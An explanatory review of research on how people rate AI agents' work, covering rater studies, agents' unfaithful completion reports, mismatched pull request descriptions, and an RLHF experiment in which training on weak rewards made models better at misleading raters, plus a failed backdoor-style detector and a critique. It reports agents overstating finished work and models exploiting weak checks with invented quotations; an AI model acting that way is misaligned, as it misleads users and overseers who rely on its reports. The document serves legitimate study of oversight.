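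Labels can also go wrong because the labeling form has no place for what happened. Who&When is a public set of 184 failed runs in which people named the agent responsible and the decisive step. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw logs for error messages and found that 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system had ended in a crash. The model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labelers mostly blamed some other agent. An earlier mistake by that agent may well have contributed, so the labels aren't necessarily false. But anyone who used the labels to improve the agents would overlook the fault in the surrounding software.

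The second stage of Rosset and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence that raters overlook visible failures. After judging the web runs themselves, the annotators saw an automatic verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their own verdicts. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred too readily to the verifier's detailed explanation, and nobody independently established which of the changed verdicts were right.

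One annotator's account suggests that at least part of the change was real. The task was to find a weekly house cleaner. The agent had filtered one website for weekly cleaning, and the annotator thought this met the requirement. But the agent recommended a cleaner from a different source, and nothing in the run confirmed that this cleaner offered weekly visits. The annotator had seen both facts but didn't connect them until reading the verifier's explanation. Afterwards, the annotator reported being more cautious about rewarding work for being plausible.

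## What raters go by when they cannot check

Raters have to rate work even when they can't check it. The annotator who approved the search for a house cleaner had seen the evidence against it, but the agent's steps looked sensible. Other raters go by how finished the result looks, or believe the agent's report that the job is done. These cues often lead to the right rating, since careful work tends to have them, but an agent can produce all of them and still get the task wrong.

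### Apparent completeness

Apparent completeness is how finished and thorough a piece of work looks to someone who has not checked it. More precisely, suppose many raters of the same kind read the trace of an agent's work without running, testing or looking up anything, then score from 0 to 10 how fully and carefully the agent carried out the request. Their average score is the work's apparent completeness for that kind of rater.

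If two agents leave identical traces, their work looks equally complete, even if one agent's spreadsheet holds the right numbers and the other's is empty. A rater who opens the file, runs the program or works out where the code fails has started to check and no longer relies on appearance alone. An expert who recognises a familiar bug in five seconds has also checked.

Readability is how easily a rater can follow the trace. A readable trace can make the work look unfinished, as when an agent writes "I changed the add form but not the edit form." A 2,000-line patch full of new test files may look thorough to a rater who can't follow any of it. Length is the number of words, lines or steps. Longer work probably looks more complete on the whole, but an agent that clicks the same unresponsive button thirty times leaves a long trace in which the failure is obvious.

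These properties don't always occur together, as two invented fixes for the same bug show. An online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more but charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly £50. One agent changes "more than 50" to "50 or more" in the code and submits the change without a report. A rater who doesn't know the project can't tell whether the agent ran any code or whether the same rule appears elsewhere in the project.

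Another agent changes "more than 50" to "more than 49". It adds tests for orders of £10, £49, £50, £51 and £100, updates the documentation, and reports that free delivery now works as promised and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but an order of £49.50 now ships free.

| | One-line fix, no report | Wrong fix with tests, documentation and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct | Incorrect |
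| Readability | High | High |
| Length | One line | Perhaps a hundred lines |
| Apparent completeness | Probably low | High |

Running the supplied tests wouldn't help the rater, because the agent chose inputs that don't trigger its mistake. A rater who tried £49.50 would see the mistake immediately, but nothing in the trace would lead them to try it.

### People checking a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft Research, of how people check an agent's work. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. They used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries, screenshots and a final answer.

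In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people might at work. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

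In the aquarium task, the agent had to find the prices of daily tickets and annual passes for two adults and two small children. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't provide them.

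The ten wrong results include cases in which the participant knew something was off but couldn't fix it. They measure how often a person and an agent together get the task wrong, not the false positive rate. The researchers were also lenient, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. The participant could easily have checked the cart but relied on the log instead.

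Eight of the twelve participants either focused on the final result or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong. This is efficient when errors show up in the answer, but an estimated ticket price looks like any other price and gives no reason to look further. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

For the next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, ticked those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions it had made. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three finished runs with each design. Two of the three runs had ended in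 a wrong answer.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct on some tasks. Participants were worst at judging wrong answers with the flowchart, the design that focused most on process. But the best and worst designs differed by six verdicts, and each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants also spent longer on the specification and opened the full log more often when using it, and the extra reading may have helped as much as the design.

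Six of the twelve participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Four cited supporting evidence. The mistake is understandable, because a flowchart can show that the agent opened the right page without showing that it read the right number.

Seeing the agent's process also helped people catch errors. One participant rejected a result after noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. People can spot a missing step in a summary of the process, but they usually can't tell from it whether a step was done badly.

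The last study compared Magentic-UI's ordinary log with a new interface that linked a specification to the relevant places in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with either interface, and half of the runs were wrong. They could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the measurements. A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

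With the new interface, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster (g = −0.65), but accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it (g = 0.85).

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
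| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants spent about four minutes on each run and accepted 46% of the wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that they rejected when they had only the ordinary log.

Participants using the ordinary log were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. This difference disappeared with the new interface. A developer who gave less weight to hesitant ratings would therefore filter out some errors made with the ordinary log but none made with the new interface.

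The researchers suspect that the ticks in the specification added to participants' confidence. They had written the specifications by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Nine participants checked parts of the work where a mistake would be clear, such as the arithmetic, and some missed errors elsewhere. They may have felt that they had checked the whole answer after confirming those parts.

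These estimates are all imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are −1.54 to 0.12 for the speed of catching errors, −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, and 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence in accepted wrong answers. The first two include zero, and the third, which is based on 22 verdicts, barely excludes it. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which some said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life, so ordinary users may accept more wrong answers than these participants did.

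### What voters prefer

Votes between competing agents give a more favourable picture. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where a user sets up a virtual computer and writes a task for it. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical machines. The user watches both replays, picks the better agent or declares a tie, and marks each attempt as correct, partially correct or wrong. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents, from paid participants and members of the public.

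Correctness was the main influence on preference. Agents that users marked correct more often also won more often. Users marked 52% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, which ranked first, as correct, compared with about 9% for GPT-4.1, which ranked near the bottom.

Voters didn't reward long runs. When they marked both agents correct, the winner took about one step fewer on average and was about two seconds quicker, but neither difference consistently affected the vote. This counts against the idea that people equate more actions with better work, though a long report might still impress a rater.

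How the agent worked also mattered. In 100 selected cases, Wang and colleagues found that voters sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made partial progress or tried to correct itself. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Agents also won more often when their written reasoning contained words such as "retry" or "mistake", and less often when they repeated the same action. But agents that used more of these reflective words were also marked correct more often, so it isn't clear whether voters liked the wording or the better work.

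One user asked agents to set a password on a PDF file, then reopen it to prove that the password worked. The losing agent spent most of its run trying to type into an unresponsive box. The winning agent set the password, closed the file and reopened it. The replay showed the password prompt, so the user could see that the task had succeeded.

Most tasks don't have such a clear outcome, and the same voter supplied both the preference and the correctness mark. A voter fooled by a wrong run would mark it correct and vote for it, which would strengthen the measured link between correctness and preference. The result shows that voters prefer the run they believe is correct, but it gives little evidence of how accurate those beliefs are.

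Three annotators independently labelled 100 of the runs and agreed fairly well about correctness, with an agreement score of 0.78. But they saw the same replays, so they could have made the same mistakes. Rosset and colleagues rechecked web runs and found that some that annotators had accepted were wrong. The paid voters also had little reason to check closely. They earned 50 US cents per qualified evaluation, which pays for roughly four minutes at the stated rate of £6 an hour.

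The researchers also cut 100 pairs of runs to their first 15 steps and collected new votes. The new ranking of agents still resembled the original, with a correlation of 0.71. Voters therefore seem to get much of the information they use from the opening of a run, though good agents presumably also start well.

### The agent's own report

How much it matters that users often rely on a coding agent's closing message depends on how often the message is wrong.

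In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on public software projects. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

A claim is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record supports. The term covers wrong explanations, miscounted files and some claims that may be true, so 37% isn't the rate at which agents falsely report finished work. The researchers couldn't resolve some claims and didn't count them as unfaithful, which lowers the figure. The sessions came from early adopters who chose to record their work, and other users' sessions might differ.

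Yang and colleagues studied what kinds of false claims agents make, using a separate set of 339 that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The set excludes false claims that nobody noticed, which may be of a different kind.

Much of the work behind these claims was real. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review) that the user cared about was unchanged. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. On the user's next attempt it hung.

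A rater who reran the 225 tests would have seen them pass and might well have approved the work with more confidence. The passing tests were sound evidence, but for something other than what the user had asked for. The rater would have had to look at the pull request to notice this.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the logs and found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. In a separate set of editing tasks, the logs contradicted claims made by the delivered agents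 in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything.

This suggests that raters can save effort by believing agents that report problems and checking those that report success. But training on approval could penalise honest reports of problems, since a rater comparing two equally incomplete pieces of work may prefer the one that looks finished.

Other tests find fewer false claims. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, flagged 15 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and confirmed 13 of them, a small number for at least 504 steps of work. In one case, Codex CLI opened its message by stating that it had implemented both requested functions, but later in the message it admitted that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. A rater who read only the opening would have thought the job was done.

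*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports tests of 14 combinations of model and software on small projects with a tempting shortcut and a hidden check. Agents rarely took the shortcut and then claimed success. In 12 runs, most combinations never did this, and Codex and Gemini CLI did it twice.

The difference from the 37% probably reflects what each team counted. In a small project with a one-line instruction, an agent has little room for an honest mistake about what its change achieved. The shortcut figure also covers only one form of false report, and the low-cost test counted others separately, such as claiming that the tests pass without having run any. Yang and colleagues looked at every checkable claim in reports on real projects, where an agent can push to the wrong place or test the wrong version.

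### Descriptions that don't match the code

Agents also write descriptions for the pull requests they submit, and reviewers may rely on these to decide which parts of the code to read.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents for how well the description matched the change. The score depended on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. Of the pull requests, 406 (1.7%) fell below the threshold for a serious mismatch. Compared with human labels on 600 pull requests, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms.

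The researchers then classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained generic or unfinished text.

A mismatch rate of 1.7% is consistent with 37% of reports containing an unfaithful claim. Gong and colleagues would give a good score to an agent that edits a form, describes the edit accurately and wrongly adds that the bug is gone, because the description matches the files. Similar limits apply to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which compares descriptions with code by the similarity of their wording. It finds that agents describe individual changes better than people do but are worse at summarising a whole pull request, and a hurried reviewer is most likely to read the summary.

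Reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions, compared with 80% of the others, so they didn't simply believe the descriptions. Much of the gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 8 of them accepted. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and "work in progress" markers, so many of these were probably obviously unfinished. Without Copilot, reviewers accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests and a little over 80% of the rest. Mismatched descriptions were still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

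These reviewers could compare the description with the list of changed files in seconds, and they had to keep working with the code afterwards. A paid rater has less at stake, and a claim that a bug is gone takes longer to test than a claim that a file has changed.

A fuller description may not make approval more likely. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analysed 80,000 GitHub pull requests for eight elements that guidelines recommend including in descriptions. Developers valued an explanation of the purpose and the code, but the best predictor of acceptance was a statement of the feedback the author wanted. The study wasn't specific to agents, and authors who ask for feedback may differ in other ways from those who don't.

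### How strong the link is

There is fairly good evidence that people accept a lot of wrong work when checking is hard. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. With only 24 verdicts, the plausible range is roughly 28 to 65%, but even 28% is high. Wen and colleagues' raters, who had more time and did quite different work, accepted about 30% of wrong programs before any RLHF.

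The evidence that these people judged by appearance is weaker. Half the participants in the flowchart study gave a reasonable process as their reason, but people may not know what caused their verdicts. Raters also have some reason to rely on the process, because an agent that visits the right pages in the right order is presumably more likely to be right than one that doesn't.

With the new interface, which showed ticks and highlighted evidence, people accepted the same number of wrong answers as before, but with more confidence. If people had judged by looks alone, they should have accepted more. But the interface also made checking easier, which may have offset the effect of its looks. The study had so few verdicts that it could have missed a change of more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

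The evidence that raters prefer work that looks extensive is weaker still. Computer Agent Arena's voters didn't favour longer runs among those they thought correct. Nobody in these studies gave some raters a wrong patch on its own and others the same patch with tests, documentation and a confident summary, then compared how often each group approved it. Running that comparison with two minutes per patch and again with an hour would show whether appearance matters more when raters have less time to check.

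## An experiment in which training raised approval of wrong programs

If raters often accept wrong work, a model trained on their verdicts could score better by producing wrong work that they accept. Wen and colleagues tested this with short programs and questions about long passages. They trained language models on rewards meant to resemble human judgment, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training.

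They were looking for an effect they call unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that it is right without being right more often, although nobody set out to make it misleading. The model doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone.

Earlier researchers had made misleading models on purpose. One group told a model to deceive people, another trained a model to write insecure code when a request contained a trigger, and a third used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. These experiments show what a misleading model can do, but they don't show whether ordinary training produces one.

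The effect also differs from most cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task. In a well-known example from 2016, a boat in a racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets, and anyone watching could see that something was wrong. Unintended sophistry is harder to produce because the model is trained only on the automatic reward, not directly on the verdicts of the people who will judge it, so whatever it does to earn that reward must also happen to convince them.

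### The problems and the model

The programming problems came from APPS, a public collection of contest-style puzzles. One is to work out whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a queue the right change. Each problem has a written description, a reference solution and a test suite, and Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

This is a strict standard, but some wrong programs meet it. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. That share depends on which programs were collected, so it doesn't carry over directly to this experiment. Still, the label "correct" is less reliable than "incorrect", since a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong. The false positive rate uses only programs that failed, so it should be more reliable than the figures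 for correctness.

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an openly available code model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained it to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems, using PPO, a standard algorithm for this stage of RLHF.

### A reward that imitates a hurried rater

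No dataset of human verdicts on such programs was large enough to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues built a substitute. They based it on a pilot study of their raters, who relied on two or three simple tests per program.

The reward imitates this. A program earns 1 if it passes the two simplest tests in its suite and 0 if it fails either. The simplest tests are the two that programs from the starting model passed most often.

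A program that passes only the two simplest of 34 tests earns the same full reward as a correct program, which passes them all. Once the model can pass those two, it earns no more reward for passing the other 32.

Wen and colleagues checked the substitute against real verdicts by measuring their correlation, which is 0 when two judgments are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

| Compared with a rater's verdict | Correlation |
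|---|---|
| Another rater's verdict | 0.63 |
| Passing the two simplest tests | 0.59 |
| Passing the full test suite | 0.49 |

Two easy tests predicted what a rater would say almost as well as a second rater did, and somewhat better than actual correctness did.

A developer who had the full test suites would train on them, so the two-test reward represents tasks where no suite exists. The reward copies a known weakness of the raters, so it isn't very surprising that the resulting programs fooled them. But any accurate imitation of these raters would have the same weakness, including a reward model trained on their verdicts. Such a model might also reward comments or a tidy layout, which the two-test reward ignores.

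### The raters and their pay

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and gave each of them ten practice programs. They dropped anyone who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's or who carelessly rejected a program after testing it with badly formatted input. The ten remaining raters were all experienced in Python, and some had a background in programming contests, so they were probably better than the average paid annotator.

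Raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs, but they couldn't copy the code, which made it harder to ask a chatbot. No rater saw the same problem twice or knew which model had written a program.

Raters chose one of five answers, from certain that the program was wrong to certain that it was right. Only answers above 50% confidence that the program was right counted as approval, so "unsure" did not. Raters earned $9 for a correct verdict given with certainty and $4 for one given at 75% confidence. They earned $1 and $2 respectively for a wrong verdict, and always $2 for "unsure".

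These payments discouraged "unsure" answers, as Wen and colleagues intended, but they also rewarded overconfidence. A rater who thought a program was 75% likely to be right would earn $7.00 on average by claiming certainty and $3.50 by answering honestly. The researchers warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities.

### What changed after training

Raters judged programs from both models on 250 problems. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

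| | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong (error rate) | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that raters approved (false positive rate) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval and the error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount, about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If correctness stays the same, each additional approval of a wrong program adds an error, while each additional approval of a correct program removes one.

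The rise in the false positive rate is consistent with this. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and measured the starting model's accuracy at about 35%. At that accuracy, about 65 of every 100 programs are wrong, and approving another 14 of them would raise the false positive rate by about 22 points. The measured rise was 18.3 points, on the problems that both models got wrong.

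There were only about 100 such problems. Wen and colleagues had chosen 100 problems that both models got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 on which they differed. They reweighted the results to estimate approval, correctness and the error rate for ordinary problems.

The effect might also have come from a few gullible raters. To check, the researchers compared each rater's error rate on the two models' programs. It rose for nine of the ten, which would happen about 1% of the time if each rater were equally likely to go up or down. A paired t-test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. If the average rise per rater was close to the overall 14.4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 29 points. The evidence that error rates rose is therefore fairly good, but the size of the rise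 is uncertain.

Laziness doesn't seem to explain it either. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. They were already using over nine of their ten minutes, so they had little time left to try harder.

After training, raters mostly approved the additional wrong programs with only 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

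### How wrong programs got through

The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Wen and colleagues include several examples.

| Problem | Tests written by the rater, all passed | Share of full suite passed by the trained model's program | Share passed by the starting model's program | Chance of passing as many random tests |
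|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count words in a text | 4 | 26.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Plan the use of winter tires | 3 | 44.7% | 34.2% | 9% |
| Split points between two parallel lines | 3 | 32.6% | 58.1% | 3.5% |

The last column applies the arithmetic of random testing. For the word-counting program it is

0.268 × 0.268 × 0.268 × 0.268 ≈ 0.005

A rater who drew four tests at random from the suite would have seen all of them pass about once in 200 tries. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their point, so luck could explain one of them, but hardly all three. The raters' own tests were much easier than the suite.

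The word-counting program shows what "easier" means here. Given a string of words separated by underscores, with some words in brackets, it has to print the length of the longest word outside the brackets and the number of words inside them. The trained model's program correctly prints 5 and 1 for "hello_(world)". For the single word "hello" it prints 0 and 0, because it records a word's length only when it reaches an underscore. For "(a_b)" it counts one word in the brackets instead of two. Testing either of these last two inputs would have exposed a mistake in seconds, but the rater's four tests missed both mistakes, and the rater was certain that the program was correct.

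If the input has three points, the smallest number allowed, the program for the parallel lines prints "Yes" without checking them. That is correct unless all three points lie on one line, so a rater who tries a small example will usually see the program succeed. The reward probably encouraged this sort of code, since the two simplest tests presumably used small inputs.

Training also made the code harder to read. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) than the starting model's, and higher cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths a program can take depending on its input. On the parallel-lines problem, the starting model's program was laid out so clearly that a rater spotted a missing condition without running it. The trained model's program had such tangled branches that raters stopped trying to read it and relied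 on tests, which it passed.

The reward did not account for readability, so this change was a side effect. Special cases for small inputs would add branches. ICLR Blogposts suggests that a cap on program length during training may also have pushed the model towards denser code.

Finally, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On the cinema problem, raters rejected the starting model's program because it looked up the previous two customers even for the first person in the queue, which they expected to cause a crash. In Python the code wouldn't crash, because an index of −1 refers to the last item, but it would wrongly treat the last customer as the one before the first. The trained model's program avoids this mistake and passed all five of the rater's tests. But it wrongly reports that the clerk can serve a customer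 who pays with 25 rubles followed by one who pays with 100, when the second customer is owed 75 rubles in change and the clerk has 25.

Avoiding crashes is a real improvement, so on a problem that both models got wrong, the trained model's program may have been less wrong, giving raters somewhat better grounds for approving it. The printed examples are mixed. The trained model's program was closer to correct on the word count and winter tires problems, but further from correct on the parallel lines problem and on a fourth problem, where it passed 26.8% of the suite against 58.3% for the starting model's. An average over all the wrong programs would show which pattern is more common.

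The trained model's programs passed the checks that raters chose. They looked no more finished than before and were, if anything, uglier, and they came without explanations. The programming results are therefore better evidence that training teaches a model to exploit weak checks than to exploit appearances.

### Arguments that sounded right

Appearances mattered more in the question-answering task. Its passages come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and average about 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Llama 2 7B, a small general model, chose an answer and wrote an argument for it.

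The researchers trained it separately with each of two reward models. One reward model was trained on 8,525 human evaluations of answers to this kind of question, and the other on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes on prompts of every kind. Unlike the two-test reward, both were based on human judgments.

The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers had hired 45 and removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. Raters could see the passage and used the full three minutes they had for each question.

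| Reward model learned from | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |

Correctness did not improve with either reward model, and it fell by 1.8 points with the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The p-value across raters was 0.003 in both cases.

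After the model was trained, raters were wrong in 58.5% of their evaluations on this task, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The error rate also rose much more than approval did, which implies that raters had become less willing to approve correct answers as well as more willing to approve wrong ones.

Both the starting model and the trained models invented quotations, but raters found the trained models' quotations more convincing. One question asked what redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals would do. A trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds, and supported this with supposed quotations estimating billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues class the statistics as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer, citing the "statement and statistics in the article", though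 even genuine statistics of this kind would not show how publishers' income would change.

The trained models' arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed that its argument was flawed. Gaps in the trained models' reasoning tended to be subtle ones between cause and effect.

These results are less reliable than the programming ones because, according to ICLR Blogposts, the training code cut most passages so short that the model couldn't have found the answer.

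### Training on full correctness

To test whether the harm came from reinforcement learning in general or from a mistake in how they ran it, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test in the suite, and an answer only if it was correct. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

Correctness rose this time, so the training procedure could improve a model when correctness was rewarded. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Raters also became more confident about the programs, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

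Approval, however, rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. A developer who compared the models by approval alone would have preferred the one trained on two easy tests, even though it had hardly improved and the one trained on the full suite had improved.

On question answering, part of the reason is that the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the model had no incentive to explain itself well. Unconvinced raters often picked "unsure", which counted against the model even when its answer was right.

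The control shows that the problem comes from the gap between the reward and correctness, but it doesn't help developers much in fixing it. It requires a full test suite or an answer key, and where those exist, developers don't need raters to judge correctness.

### A detector that failed

A tool that examines a model's internal workings might detect misleading output that raters miss. Researchers at Anthropic had built a simple one for "sleeper agents", models trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the request. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it read a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction, then scored new outputs by how far their activations lay along it.

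This worked almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gets 50%.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own trained model and strengthened it with a small neural network. Even with the best settings they found, it did little better than guessing at telling wrong programs from correct ones. They conclude that misleading behavior that arises by accident can be inherently different from behavior that researchers install on purpose, and that success in detecting the installed kind is a poor guide to detecting the accidental kind.

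The detector may have failed for a simpler reason. A sleeper agent behaves in two distinct ways depending on the trigger, and its activations probably differ clearly between them. The trained code model did the same thing every time, writing a program likely to pass simple tests, and some of those programs were wrong. A seven-billion-parameter model may often have had no internal signal of which ones were wrong. The experiment can't show whether the model had this information and hid it, or lacked it.

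### How far the results reach

Wen and colleagues list several limits. They studied only two kinds of task. They suggest the findings would extend to open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering, but they didn't test this. Their raters had similar levels of skill, so the experiment can't show how experts or novices would have done. They used only one time limit per task. Raters only judged whether an output was right, and they might be harder to fool if they gave more detailed feedback, such as marking which part of a program looks suspicious.

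The age and size of the models also matter. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the paper on DeepSeek-Coder from 2024, and both models were small even then. A stronger model could solve many more of these problems and would gain less from special cases that work only on small inputs. But on problems beyond its ability, it might be better at finding wrong programs that look right in testing. We can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

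It also compares only one trained model per reward with the model before training. A second training run might have produced different behaviors, because many kinds of wrong program pass two easy tests.

The experiment also did not involve agents. Each rater judged one short program or one argument, with no trajectory to read, repository to search or closing message to assess. Rating an agent's work is harder, which would tend to raise the share of wrong work that raters accept. But agent training can also use more thorough automatic tests than the two that supplied the reward here.

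## Criticism of the experiment and the authors' reply

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to extend this experiment by replacing the human feedback with feedback from AI models. When they reran the question-answering part with Wen and colleagues' code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before training, the model answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues hadn't known.

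Chandna and colleagues then looked for the cause and found flaws that they think explain much of the published result. They describe these flaws in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine learning conference, and in a longer version on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, which includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training has that effect.

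### Questions the model couldn't answer

The code cut each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but that is more than eight times the limit in the code.

Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the short one contained enough information to answer the question. It judged the short version insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 95% and 92% of the same questions correctly from the full stories.

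These figures limit how much the model could have learned. If it answers every answerable validation question correctly and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

13.6% + (86.4% ÷ 2) = 56.8%

The starting model was already right about 52% of the time, so it could gain only about five points. The real limit may be a little higher, because the opening of a story can hint at an answer without settling it. Still, it's not surprising that correctness didn't improve. The model could earn more reward only by arguing better for its guesses.

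The reward models were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. This may be why the trained models' invented quotations became more convincing.

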